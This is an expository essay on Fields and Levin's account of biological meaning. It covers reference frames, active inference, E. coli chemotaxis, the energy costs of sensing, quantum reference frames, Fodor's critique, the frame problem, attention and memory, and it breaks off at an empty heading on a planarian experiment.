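# Chris Fields and Michael Levin on how living systems create meaning

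## What do Fields and Levin mean by "meaning"?

*How Do Living Systems Create Meaning?* (2020), by Chris Fields and Michael Levin, is about how things in the world come to mean something to organisms. Fields is a physicist and philosopher, and Levin is a developmental biologist whose laboratory is in Tufts University's Department of Biology. The paper appeared on 11 November 2020 in the journal *Philosophies*, in *Renegotiating Disciplinary Fields in the Life Sciences*, a special issue on where the borders between biological disciplines should run. Fields and Levin address the broader border between biology and the study of mind. They argue that the question of how meaning arises in living things "unifies the biological and cognitive sciences across both organizational and temporal scales". The organizational scales run from molecules and cells up to bodies and groups. For temporal scales,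 the paper's list of abbreviations includes both the picosecond and the million years.

In the abstract of their paper, Fields and Levin describe meaning as the semantics of perceptions, representations and actions. Semantics usually concerns what words and sentences stand for. In biology, a signal's meaning is what it signifies to the system that receives it, and the evidence for that meaning is how the signal affects what the system does.

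When sugar dissolved in water is more concentrated on one side than the other, a chemist can describe the gradient completely, with concentrations and rates of diffusion, without mentioning food. To a bacterium that lives on sugar, the same gradient means something like "food this way", and the bacterium swims up it. As *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* points out, the sugar molecules do not pull the bacterium along, any more than the light bouncing off a mouse pushes a cat towards the mouse.

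Organisms can also misread signals. *The Semiosis of “Side Effects” in Genetic Interventions* gives the example of *E. coli* swimming towards an artificial sweetener, which the bacterium treats as food. "Food" here describes the cell's response, not the molecule's nutritional value. In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) require any account of what an internal state is about to allow for such mistakes, among other things. Following the philosopher William Ramsey, they add that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it. Skin darkens in the sun, yet few people would say that a tan represents the sun. The distinction is less clear than this example suggests, because a tan benefits the organism by protecting its skin. Still, a theory of meaning for all life has to explain how the bacterium's response differs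 from a tan.

### From language to life

The older view limits meaning to much more complex organisms. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking consists of operations on symbols in the brain, which combine by rules much as words do. Ramstead and colleagues describe later theories in which these symbols get their content from innate concepts, from their biological function, or from conscious experience. On this view, a creature without such symbols may react to its surroundings, but it has no internal states that are about anything. Fodor applied the view to single-celled pond organisms in a 1986 paper titled "Why paramecia don't have mental representations". The reference list of *How Do Living Systems Create Meaning?*, which is in order of citation, begins with Fodor's book and ends with his paper on paramecia.

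Research on cognition in simple organisms challenges Fodor's view. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, reviewed the evidence for cognitive capacities in bacteria and found parallels with animals in both molecular mechanism and function. *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo* describes such research as a move from a human-centred to a life-centred view, in which cognition is the ability to register information, remember significant experiences and act to improve one's chances of survival. Levin came to the subject from embryology. The questions in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) include how cells' ability to build a correct organ relates to the purposeful activity of brains.

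Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If cognition means registering information and acting to survive, single cells have it, and Fodor could accept every experiment but keep the word "representation" for something else. Defenders of the life-centred view need to justify their broader use of these words by explaining together things that the narrower use treats as separate. So Fields and Levin's claim to unify two sciences matters more than whether the word "meaning" applies to a bacterium.

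In *Scale-Free Communication?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Warsaw, Rorot (2025) examined how scientists use the word "communication" in over a million articles from biology and cognitive science. Rorot found one core meaning at every scale, involving a sender, a receiver and a signal, but scientists decide what a signal means differently for cells than for whole organisms. This suggests that in 2020 Fields and Levin were proposing a common account that working biologists did not yet share. It cannot show that cells and animals have different kinds of meaning, because it concerns only the habits of researchers. Rorot proposes connecting the scales by extending "meaning as control", an idea from ecological psychology.

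Fields and Levin divide the problem into four questions and give each a section of the paper. How does a living system pick out some parts of its surroundings as objects and leave the rest as background? How does its attention move from one object to another? How does it form and keep memories, including memories of what it has itself perceived and done? And how does it refer its perceptions, actions and memories to itself? Psychologists usually ask such questions about animals with brains. Fields and Levin ask them about living systems in general, so an account that requires a cortex or a language can only cover a special case. The questions also depend on one another. A cell cannot attend to food that it doesn't distinguish from the water around it, and a memory helps the cell only if it bears on what the cell does next.

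### Active inference and free energy

Fields and Levin answer these questions partly with active inference, the theory that a system both revises its expectations and acts on the world so that its expectations and inputs agree. Active inference is based on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed as a theory of the brain and later extended to all life. Levin already knew the principle well from working with Friston on how cells find their proper place in a growing body.

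Ramstead and colleagues write that a living body is dead when it reaches thermodynamic equilibrium with its surroundings. An organism persists by keeping its temperature, chemistry and much else within a small range, and by returning to that range after disturbances. According to the free energy principle, one can describe any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings in this way as minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

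To say what "distinct" means, the theory uses a Markov blanket, the set of boundary states through which a system and its environment influence each other. Sensory states carry influence inwards and active states carry it outwards. In a bacterium the receptors on the surface would be sensory and the motors that drive swimming would be active. Inside and outside affect each other all the time, but only through these states, so that

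p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket).

Once the state of the boundary is known, the inside holds no further information about the outside. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) uses this division to justify treating the internal states as if they carried out statistical inference about what lies beyond the boundary. If a conjecture the paper relies on is right, any large enough system has at least an approximate blanket, so having one is not enough to distinguish living systems from nonliving ones.

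The second ingredient is a generative model, the system's built-in or learned expectations about what causes its inputs. Variational free energy, F, measures how badly the system's current estimate and its current input fit that model:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here o is the observation, the state of the sensors. The hidden state s is whatever produces the observation but can't be sensed directly. The generative model p(o, s) is the joint probability of an observation and a hidden state. The system's current estimate, q(s), assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and E_q is the average over hidden states, weighted by q(s). The symbol ln is the natural logarithm.

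By the rules of probability p(o, s) = p(s | o) p(o), where p(s | o) is the probability of the hidden state given the observation. Substituting this into the formula gives

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

The term ln p(o) comes out of the average because it does not depend on s. The rest of the average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q(s) from p(s | o), a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise (or surprisal) of the observation, which is large when the model gives that observation a low probability. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and the two are equal when the estimate q(s) matches p(s | o) exactly.

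The two terms correspond to two ways of reducing mismatch. Perception shrinks the divergence by changing q(s). Action can lower the surprise by changing the world and, as a result, the next observation.

Suppose a cell's model puts the probability of food nearby at 0.8. Its receptor is on 90 per cent of the time when there is food and 10 per cent of the time when there is none. If the receptor is now off, a reading with a probability of 0.26 under the model (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), the surprise is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. If the cell's estimate stays at 0.8, F is about 1.86. Revising the estimate to the 0.31 that the reading warrants removes the divergence and lowers F to 1.35. Further revision can't lower F, but the cell can lower it by swimming until the receptor turns on. That reading has a probability of 0.74, so F falls to about 0.30 once the cell updates its estimate.

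### Needs as expectations

In this example, the cell's need for food consists entirely of the figure of 0.8. For an otherwise identical cell with a figure of 0.2, "off" would be the likely reading, and moving towards food would raise F. The receptor and the water are the same in both cases, but an "off" reading means trouble to the first cell and normal conditions to the second. The theory thus treats a need such as staying fed as an expectation of being fed, which the organism acts to make true.

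The expectation must also hold when the evidence contradicts it. A cell that lowered its 0.8 after every hungry hour would end up minimising free energy while it starved. Some expectations therefore have to be fixed by the kind of body the organism has, and the theory ties them to the states in which such an organism is usually found. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) describes how the active states steer the system back towards its range of preferred states after any disturbance. Similarly, *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) describes living as continually producing sensory evidence for one's own existence. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) goes further and treats the free-energy principle as a study of survival, in which inference and learning arise only because environments are complex.

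"Expectation" is a technical word here, and a cell can have one without believing anything. According to Ramstead and colleagues, the organism never computes F, and its generative model is implicit in the way its states change. It only looks from outside as if the organism were inferring what surrounds it. They still argue that this description supplies a formal semantics, a principled way to assign content to an organism's internal states. They call their position a kind of organism-centred fictionalism. Fields and Levin's title suggests a stronger claim, that living systems create the meaning and the scientist finds it there.

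Another worry is that the description fits too many things. Engineers build controllers that return a machine to a set state after a disturbance, and *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* itself draws the comparison. On this description, a thermostat could count as a device that expects twenty degrees. *Every body’s gotta eat*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Edinburgh, objects that the free energy account does not distinguish a mechanism that merely keeps some quantity steady from an agent that produces itself. Guénin--Carlut (2026), in *A Tale of Two Principles*, describes a fierce debate over whether the free energy principle is adequate to life and cognition at all.

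How much this weakens Fields and Levin's argument depends on how much of it rests on active inference. The order of their headings suggests that active inference is secondary to reference frames. The first substantial section is titled "Meanings Require Reference Frames". A reference frame is an internal standard, physically built into a system, against which the system detects and compares differences. The section discusses the bacterium, then the energy such standards require, and only then the claim that reference frames set Bayesian expectations. If the argument follows that order, the standard explains the expectation, and the 0.8 in the example would be a consequence of how the cell is built. They return to active inference by name in the section on attention.

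The two vocabularies also overlap. Fields and Levin identify reference frames with attractors, the states towards which a system tends to return, and Ramstead and colleagues use attractors to define the states typical of an organism. Fields and Friston later brought reference frames into the free energy principle itself, in work that Guénin--Carlut discusses as a "relational" form of the principle. Fields and Levin could drop the formula for F from the 2020 paper and still claim that meaning needs an internal standard that uses energy. They would then lose a single quantity that covers both perception and action, and they would need another account of how a cell's standards guide what it does. The thermostat would still be a problem, since its set point is an internal standard too.

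## How does a difference in the world come to mean something to a cell?

In *How Do Living Systems Create Meaning?*, Fields and Levin start from physics, treating the interaction between a system and its environment as an exchange of information across the boundary between them. For a bacterium, that boundary is the cell membrane. A stone in a stream also exchanges heat and momentum with its surroundings, so Fields and Levin still have to explain why the bacterium's exchange means something to it.

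The paper cites the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) defined information as a difference that makes a difference. The first difference is in the world, such as more sugar here than there. The second is a change in whatever registers the first. Bateson's example is a piece of chalk, which has endlessly many differences within it and between it and other things, only a few of which affect anyone who looks at it. *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2021) applies the phrase to cells, saying that information is meaningful to a cell if it makes a difference to what the cell does.

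To register a difference, a system needs a reference frame to measure it from. Fields and colleagues give the example of an electron's spin, which a physicist can call "up" or "down" only relative to some axis. If the axis changed at random from one measurement to the next, the readings would be noise, however good the instrument. Levin reached a related conclusion from his work on cell voltages in growing tissue. In *Conversation between Douglas Brash, Chris Fields and Michael Levin 2*, he recalls that the anatomy turned out to depend on the difference in voltage between neighbouring cells. He had first expected particular voltages to correspond to particular organs.

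### Chemotaxis in *E. coli*

Fields and Levin's first worked example is chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The cell alternates between swimming straight (a run) and turning at random on the spot (a tumble). A run lasts about a second by default, ten times as long as a tumble, according to *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell*. The cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends before random jostling turns it around. Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that it instead compares concentrations over time along a run. If conditions are improving, the run lasts longer.

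The receptors in the membrane control an enzyme, CheA. When active, CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, and another enzyme, CheZ, removes them. CheY with a phosphate attached (CheY-P) diffuses to the motors that turn the flagella, the long filaments that drive swimming. While the motors turn counter-clockwise, the flagella form a bundle and the cell runs. CheY-P makes a motor more likely to switch to clockwise, which breaks up the bundle and starts a tumble. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to a receptor, it lowers CheA's activity, so the level of CheY-P falls and the run lengthens.

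This pathway alone would leave the cell running for as long as aspartate was plentiful, whether or not the concentration was still rising. A slower process prevents that. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity, and CheB removes them. In a minimal model, CheR works on inactive receptors and CheB on active ones, so that the methylation level m changes at the rate

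dm/dt = k_R(1 − a) − k_B a,

where a is the activity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k_R and k_B are the rates of the two enzymes. Methylation stops changing when a = k_R/(k_R + k_B). The attractant concentration does not appear in that expression, so activity returns to the same baseline at any steady concentration. The methylation level at which it settles does depend on the concentration and serves as a short memory of it.

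Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured how strongly and how quickly single cells respond, so we can follow one rise in attractant through the pathway. Suppose a cell sits in 1 micromolar aspartate with a baseline activity of 0.40, and the concentration jumps by 5 per cent. Given the measured response, activity drops almost at once to about 0.29, CheY-P falls too, and the cell keeps running. Methylation then brings activity back up to about 0.36 after 7 seconds and 0.39 after 20. By then the cell has almost stopped responding, although the aspartate concentration is still 5 per cent higher than before. If the concentration now falls back to 1 micromolar, activity jumps to about 0.5 and the cell tumbles sooner, so the same concentration that had no effect at the start now counts as a change for the worse.

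Fields and colleagues identify the reference frame as the default ratio of CheY-P to unphosphorylated CheY. The cell treats a stimulus as good on one side of this ratio and bad on the other. They reverse the two sides, saying that high CheY-P produces straight swimming, but more CheY-P promotes tumbling, as *Developing Stochastic Models for Spatial Inference* describes. The error doesn't affect their argument, which only needs a value at which behaviour switches. Their choice of frame is incomplete, though, because a fixed ratio can't hold a record of what the water was like a few seconds ago. The methylation level holds that record, and it changes over time. The cell's standard is better understood as a fixed baseline together with a memory that keeps resetting the receptors so that the baseline stands for "no change".

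### The energy cost

Fields and Levin's next claim is that a reference frame takes energy to build and use. They cite the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A cell has only so many receptors to methylate, so it must overwrite old records to make new ones. At room temperature the minimum is

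1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 298 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit.

Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, does not on its own support Fields and Levin's description of detection as "energetically expensive". Splitting one molecule of ATP, which cells use for energy, yields roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules in a living cell, enough to erase nearly 30 bits at that minimum. Mattingly and colleagues report that a typical *E. coli* in a gradient about a centimetre long gains about 0.01 bits per second about the changes it swims through. At Landauer's minimum, the energy from one ATP would be enough for about 50 minutes of this.

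Better support comes from the energy real cells use. According to *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation*, *E. coli* uses about a tenth as much energy to respond and adapt to one step in concentration as it uses over the same period to keep its sensing apparatus running. In doing so, the cell measures less than one bit of information. Most of the energy therefore goes to upkeep, which continues whether or not anything happens outside. Energy isn't the only limit. NWO (2015), the Dutch research council, describes work by researchers who found that a cell's accuracy depends on whichever of time, energy or signalling proteins it has least of. *E. coli*'s network appears to balance the three so that none is wasted.

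Some standards may not need fuel. *Unraveling Adaptation in Eukaryotic Pathways* presents simple models of protocells, hypothetical precursors of living cells, that respond to a stimulus and then return to baseline using only the energy the stimulus brings. In the bacterial pathway, by contrast, the cell burns energy constantly, and the more it burns, the more exactly it returns to its baseline. This link between energy and precision may be enough for Fields and Levin's purposes, because a baseline that drifted with every change in the surroundings would be of little use as a standard.

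### What a cell expects and what it detects

The return to baseline makes the cell's reference frame an attractor. Fields and colleagues give another example, the resting voltage across a cell's membrane, which is the standard against which the cell counts as more or less polarised. In the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, blocking the channels between neighbouring cells during regeneration alters this voltage, and a head with a complete working brain can then grow where a tail should. This suggests that changing the standard can change the outcome of the same injury. But blocking the channels also stops other signals from passing between the cells, so the experiment doesn't show that the voltage change alone caused the result.

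Fields and Levin then treat attractors as expectations. When activity in *E. coli* sits at its baseline, the cell in effect expects the next few seconds to resemble the last few, and a departure from baseline registers the error. The hungry cell's 0.8 probability of food is a different kind of expectation, because it represents a need and the cell acts to make it true. *E. coli* climbing a gradient does not try to get back to "no change". When activity falls below baseline, the cell keeps running, which prolongs the departure. The baseline works like the zero on a scale, and the cell's preference for aspartate lies in how activity above and below that zero controls its motors. Fields and Levin need both a zero and a preference, and calling both "expectations" obscures the difference.

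Fields and Levin then argue that only meaningful differences are detectable. They count a difference as detected when at least one bit flips, meaning that some component of a "pointer state" changes, as the needle of a dial does. A cell without a reference frame for a difference has no such component to change, so the difference does not exist for that cell.

A real bacterium's internal signals fluctuate all the time. In a gradient where aspartate rises by 10 per cent per millimetre, a cell typically moves about 12 micrometres up or down in one second, which changes the concentration around it by about 0.1 per cent. On Mattingly and colleagues' figures, that shifts CheA activity by about 0.003, while the activity varies by about 0.08 for internal reasons. Most changes in CheA activity, and many of the tumbles that follow, therefore have nothing to do with aspartate, though they still make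 a difference to what the cell does. So a change in the cell's internal state is not enough for detection, even when it changes the cell's behaviour. The cell detects the gradient only in a statistical sense, in that over many runs, those that happen to go uphill last slightly longer.

This noise was central to a 2026 debate about chemotaxis. Since Howard Berg and Edward Purcell's 1977 paper, biophysicists had mostly believed that *E. coli* senses about as well as physics allows, given that molecules reach its receptors at random. In a 2026 *Nature Physics* paper, Mattingly and colleagues found that the cell encodes about a hundredth of the information carried by those arrivals. The proportion reaches a tenth in steeper gradients, mainly because even a poor sensor does fairly well there. In their simulations, an ideal cell that used every arrival climbed gradients much faster than *E. coli*.

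Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, argues that wasting information in this way need not make a cell bad at finding food. After a tumble, *E. coli* sets off in a random direction regardless of what its receptors detect. Noise lengthens some runs and shortens others, and in a shallow gradient these errors cancel out on average. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, by contrast, estimates which way the gradient points and then goes that way, so noise directly causes errors in its direction. However, Endres's model keeps the strength of the cell's response fixed, and a cell with a cleaner signal could presumably respond more strongly. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) cites work in which bacteria transfer as much predictive information as their resources allow.

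The lost 99 per cent was useful information. Mattingly and colleagues counted only information about whether the concentration was rising or falling, which is exactly what a climbing cell needs, and the cell loses it because its own chemistry is noisy. The loss therefore doesn't prove that cells ignore what is meaningless to them. It is still consistent with Fields and Levin's argument, because they claim that whatever a cell detects has meaning for it, not that a cell detects everything that would help it. Their account does have to separate meaning from usefulness, because a faint trace of food that doesn't change the cell's behaviour means nothing to the cell, even if following it would have saved its life.

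The last step of the argument is that if meaning depends on reference frames, new meanings evolve when new frames do. Fields and Levin cite a 2015 experiment in which biologists put the daily clock of a photosynthetic bacterium into *E. coli*, which has no such clock. The *E. coli* gained an internal standard for time of day, but it is less clear whether it also gained a meaning. By Bateson's phrase, it would do so only once something the cell does depends on the clock, so evolution has to produce a use for the frame as well as the frame itself.

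### Quantum reference frames

The 2021 paper rebuilds this argument on quantum theory. It starts with two physical systems, A and B, such as a cell and its surroundings, and makes two assumptions. Both are finite, and they are not entangled, so each has a state of its own. Fields and colleagues then write the interaction between them as

H_AB = β k_B T Σᵢ αᵢ(t) Mᵢ.

H_AB is the operator for the energy of the interaction. Each Mᵢ is a measurement that one system makes on the other. It has two possible results, +1 and −1, so it is in effect a yes-or-no question. The weights αᵢ(t) set how much each measurement contributes at a given time. The factor β depends on how efficiently the system uses energy and is never smaller than ln 2, so each measurement uses at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, which is Landauer's limit. A reference frame becomes a quantum reference frame, the physical process inside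 a system that fixes what "+1" and "−1" refer to.

Unlike the 2020 argument, the formalism doesn't have to assume the boundary. Any two systems that meet the two conditions can influence each other only through the answers to these questions, so the set of answers is a Markov blanket. The formalism also implies that nobody can describe a reference frame completely in words or numbers. A sender can report that a spin points up, but the receiver can't tell which direction "up" is unless they already share an axis. Passing on a frame therefore requires passing on something physical. In the case of the transplanted clock, a laboratory could receive the clock's genes as a text file, but the text would be useless without a cell whose machinery already reads genes in the same way.

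It also follows that each system can detect only what its own frames pick out, and that the environment does not come divided into objects and features. Fields and colleagues conclude that *E. coli* moves through three-dimensional space without a frame for three dimensions. Its only spatial frame is the line from its front to its back, and it has no known way to register the angle it turns when it tumbles.

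One could reach that conclusion about *E. coli* from its anatomy, without quantum theory. The ratio of CheY-P to CheY is an ordinary chemical quantity, and Mattingly and colleagues account for the cell's sensing with classical statistics. Fields and colleagues argue that cells compute in a quantum way because, by their calculation, keeping every protein's shape and position in a definite classical state at the atomic scale would take far more power than a cell has. They acknowledge that quantum coherence is hard to observe in living things. In *Neurons as hierarchies of quantum reference frames*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2022) extended the approach to nerve cells. For chemotaxis, the quantum version offers generality more than new predictions. The drawback of this generality is that the equation holds for any two systems that meet its conditions, alive or not.

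### Fodor's paramecium

Jerry Fodor's 1986 paper on paramecia questions the step from detecting a difference to having meaning. If psychologists credit people with mental representations because people respond to their surroundings, the same reasoning seems to extend to single-celled organisms. Fodor distinguished people from paramecia by the kinds of property they can respond to. When a paramecium swims away from light, a law of nature can connect the light's intensity to the organism's chemistry, and the explanation is complete. People also respond to properties that appear in no law of nature, such as being a crumpled shirt. Fodor credits people with representations because explaining how someone picks out a crumpled shirt requires saying that the person saw certain shapes and colours and inferred the rest.

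*E. coli* does badly by this standard. The rate at which aspartate concentration rises is a lawful physical property, and the chemistry from receptor to motor fully explains the cell's response to it. Saying that the rise "means food" seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Fields and Levin cite a 2006 study of discrimination learning in paramecia. Such learning shows that a cue's effect on an organism can change with experience, but it doesn't refute Fodor's point. A paramecium that learns to respond differently to light and dark is still responding to brightness, which is a lawful property.

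A better reply is that *E. coli* treats some molecules alike even though they form no natural chemical group. It senses amino acids, sugars and peptides with different receptors, which all act on the same CheA and CheY. Most of these molecules share the property of being good for *E. coli*, which no law of chemistry covers. To explain why the cell treats them alike, a biologist has to mention what they do for it. Fodor could answer that each receptor still responds to its own lawful property, and that the cell infers nothing. That is correct, and it means *E. coli* lacks representations in Fodor's sense. But it doesn't refute the weaker claim that Fields and Levin need, which is that describing what a signal means to a cell explains something that the chemistry of each receptor does not.

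That claim also needs an account of mistakes. According to *Goals go all the way down* (2025), an essay on a dialogue between Levin and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Levin holds that any system capable of error already has norms. But a cell's norms have to come from what it needs to survive, not from its reference frame. When *E. coli* swims towards an artificial sweetener, its receptors, memory and baseline all work properly, and the response is an error only because the sweetener will not feed the cell.

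Bartlett and colleagues (2025) discuss a way to make this precise, called semantic information, which is roughly the information a system uses to keep itself going. The physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed testing for it by scrambling the link between a system's internal state and its surroundings, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the system lasts less long. Chemotaxis seems likely to pass this test, since Mattingly and colleagues note that in water with uneven chemistry, bacteria that steer do better than bacteria that only swim.

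Skin that tans would probably pass as well, since people whose skin darkened at random times would suffer more sun damage. Fields and Levin could reply that the pigment cells measure something against a standard of their own, although the skin colour they produce represents nothing. Readers who think this still counts too much as meaning will want a stricter condition than the reference frame provides.

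## How do objects, attention, memory and a self follow?

*E. coli* can climb a gradient by following a quantity, without picking out any particular thing in the water. A cat hunting a mouse has to treat the mouse as one thing that stays the same while it runs, turns and disappears behind a chair. In *How Do Living Systems Create Meaning?*, Fields and Levin extend the idea of a reference frame to this case by treating objects themselves as reference frames.

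Fields, Albarracin and colleagues (2025), in *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, illustrate this with someone walking into their office and seeing their laptop. Its size, shape, colour and markings stay the same from day to day and make up its "reference state". A network in the owner's brain encodes these features and their expected values, which distinguishes the laptop from the desk and everything else on it. Another network registers the laptop's "pointer state", the features that can change while it remains the same laptop, such as the text on the screen. The owner can read the pointer state only after recognising the laptop, because a new message on an unidentified screen could be anyone's. Fields and colleagues estimate that an adult human brain has hundreds of thousands of such frames or more.

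Stable features can't settle every question of identity. If a colleague swapped the laptop overnight for a perfect copy, the owner wouldn't notice, because every feature would match. The network recognises a kind of thing so narrow that it usually has one member. Being the same laptop also depends on its history. For this reason, a 2012 article by Fields, which Fields and Levin cite, adds causal constraints to the idea of an object.

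A bacterial receptor recognises a kind too, since it responds to any aspartate molecule. So does a cell that helps to eliminate less fit neighbours in a growing tissue, a process called cell competition that Fields and Levin also cite. Their evidence for tracking individuals comes mainly from infants and adult brains. The mechanism may well be continuous from a bacterial receptor to a person recognising a laptop, but the cellular examples are evidence only for recognising kinds.

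Tracking an object also requires frames for space. As evidence of such frames, the paper cites two families of signalling proteins, Wnt and BMP. In animal embryos, these form gradients that mark out the head-to-tail and back-to-belly axes, much like coordinates on a graph. The paper also cites place cells and grid cells in the brains of mammals, which fire according to where the animal is. Fields and colleagues credit vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and most insects and other arthropods with spatial frames, but leave open how many other organisms have them.

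### The frame problem

To recognise the laptop tomorrow, its owner has to assume that nothing done in the meantime has changed it in a way that matters. That assumption raises the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced in 1969. A machine that uses formal logic to reason about a changing world must work out, after every action, which facts to update and which to leave alone. If a robot moves a cup, the tea inside moves too, but the cup's colour and the door's position stay the same.

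Dietrich and Fields (2020) point out in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems* that in a closed world the problem is only one of speed. With 20 objects that have 10 properties each, the robot could check all 200 combinations after each action. An open environment has no complete list of combinations to check. Dietrich and Fields model a finite agent in an environment larger than itself, so part of the environment is always hidden from the agent. What the agent will sense next depends partly on how this hidden part affects the visible part. To predict its next input reliably, the agent would need a complete theory of the hidden part, but it can test such a theory only through the hidden part's visible effects.

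Dietrich and Fields then argue that the frame problem is equivalent to the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. The argument runs in both directions:

- Suppose the agent can't solve the frame problem. Then it can't deduce the state of the whole system, itself included, or the program that drives it. It therefore can't build a procedure that decides whether that program halts.
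- Suppose instead that no procedure can solve the halting problem. Then, they argue, the agent can't rule out that its own next state is a halting state, even if someone gives it the complete current state. It therefore can't predict what happens next.

The second step doesn't work as stated. Anyone who has a program and its complete current state can run the program for one step and see whether it stops. Turing's result concerns whether a program will *ever* stop. Dietrich and Fields also appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can recognise the programs that solve the frame problem. But a program might solve it even if nobody could certify that it did.

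A weaker conclusion holds without any theory of computation. An agent that can't observe part of its environment can't rule out surprises from that part, so every practical solution to the frame problem is a rule of thumb that may fail without warning. Dietrich and Fields cite climate change, antibiotic resistance and the Covid-19 pandemic as cases where people failed to foresee side effects. This limit applies equally to people, bacteria and robots, so it can't by itself show that living systems have meaning and machines lack it.

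In *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem*, Fields and Glazebrook (2023) derive a related limit from quantum theory. Two systems are entangled when their joint state does not split into a separate state for each. Fields and Glazebrook argue that an agent cannot tell whether its action has changed the entanglement within its environment, because it receives only a finite set of yes-or-no answers at its boundary, and those answers don't determine how the parts of the environment are entangled. So no finite system can establish that all the effects of an action stay within one part of its surroundings.

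An organism therefore has to start from the frames it already has and ignore most of what they leave out. It can't first work out everything that is relevant and then attend to that.

### Attention and salience

An organism can detect more differences than it can pursue at once. Fields and Levin say that threats, food and possible mates are salient by default, while other things become salient through experience. An antigen, a molecule that the immune system recognises as foreign, triggers the production of antibodies against it, which makes the same antigen more salient. Loss of sight makes sounds and touch more salient. Other species can exploit default salience. Fields and Levin cite a 1978 report of an anglerfish with a lure that looks like a small fish, which works because the anglerfish's prey can't easily ignore food.

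Their third point is that control of salience is spread across a network, whether of genes or neurons. *E. coli*'s choice between two sugars shows why a single switch would be inadequate. While glucose is plentiful, the cell makes little of the machinery it needs to use lactose. One protein, the repressor, blocks the relevant genes until lactose is present. Another boosts those genes when glucose is scarce. Lactose matters more to the cell when there is little else to eat, so its salience depends on both proteins. A system that has to weigh food against danger needs a network with many more connections.

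Fields and Levin also hold that differences in salience amplify themselves. The antibody case suggests how. Immune cells that bind an antigen multiply, and some persist as memory cells, so the next encounter produces a faster and larger response. A small lead can also grow quickly when attention goes to one thing at a time. Suppose two objects start with saliences of 1.05 and 1.00, and in each round the more salient object gets all the attention and gains 10 per cent, while the other loses 10 per cent. After five rounds the saliences are about 1.69 and 0.59, a ratio of nearly three to one. The rates are invented, but under any rule of this kind an animal absorbed in feeding could stop noticing predators, so something has to be able to interrupt its attention.

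In their 2025 model, Fields and colleagues treat attention as control over which reference frames are in use. Running a frame takes energy, and organisms have little to spare, so an executive system divides energy among the frames and turns off those that aren't producing useful information or action. In active inference, the corresponding quantity is precision, the confidence a system places in a given input. Frames that monitor the state of the body can override the executive, so hunger or pain can interrupt whatever it is attending to.

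Some frames can't run at the same time even with unlimited energy. Two measurements commute if doing them in either order gives the same result, and only frames that commute can combine into a larger one. Too little energy can also prevent frames that commute from running at the same time. Switching attention then means stopping one set of frames and starting another.

In this model, the executive is also an agent with its own boundary, and the frames it controls are its environment. If every executive needed another to direct its attention, the explanation would never end. The regress stops only if some executive has few enough frames to run them all at once.

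The model fits animals with brains better than bacteria. *E. coli* keeps its sensing apparatus running even when nothing is happening outside, so it evidently doesn't turn this frame off moment to moment to save energy. Its choice between sugars is closer to the model's description of attention, because the cell avoids making machinery it doesn't currently need.

### Inherited and learned memory

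Noticing a change requires some record of how things were. Fields and colleagues describe the simplest possible clock as one that can count only to one. A system with only that clock has no past to compare with the present. To compare them, it needs a clock that records its ticks and somewhere to store records of events. Those records can be outside the body, as in an ant's scent trail, or inside it, as in the methylation of *E. coli*'s receptors.

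Genomes are a much older kind of record. Fields and Levin describe inherited memory as encoding both an organism's form and how it functions. They quote François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who discovered how some genes regulate others and concluded in 1961 that the genome contains "a coordinated program of protein synthesis and the means of controlling its execution". By changing a regulatory gene, evolution can give an old signal a new effect. Such a change can alter when and where an organism makes a part, and which signals prompt it to do so, without altering the part itself.

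Fields and Levin cite a 2009 study of *E. coli* by Amir Mitchell and colleagues that shows such a memory. In a mammal's gut, the bacterium usually meets lactose before it meets maltose, another sugar. When lactose arrives, the cells start to turn on their maltose genes too. Mitchell and colleagues found that strains that evolved in the laboratory with lactose but no maltose lost this response. Selection had built the order of the sugars into the way the cells regulate their genes, so no single cell had to learn it.

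The evidence for learning within one lifetime is more mixed. Fields and Levin cite work on slime moulds and plants, including a 2016 experiment by Monica Gagliano and colleagues, who reported that pea seedlings learned to associate a fan's breeze with light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2020 and found no such learning. A flatworm experiment that Levin and Fields took part in supports their case better.

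### The planarian experiment

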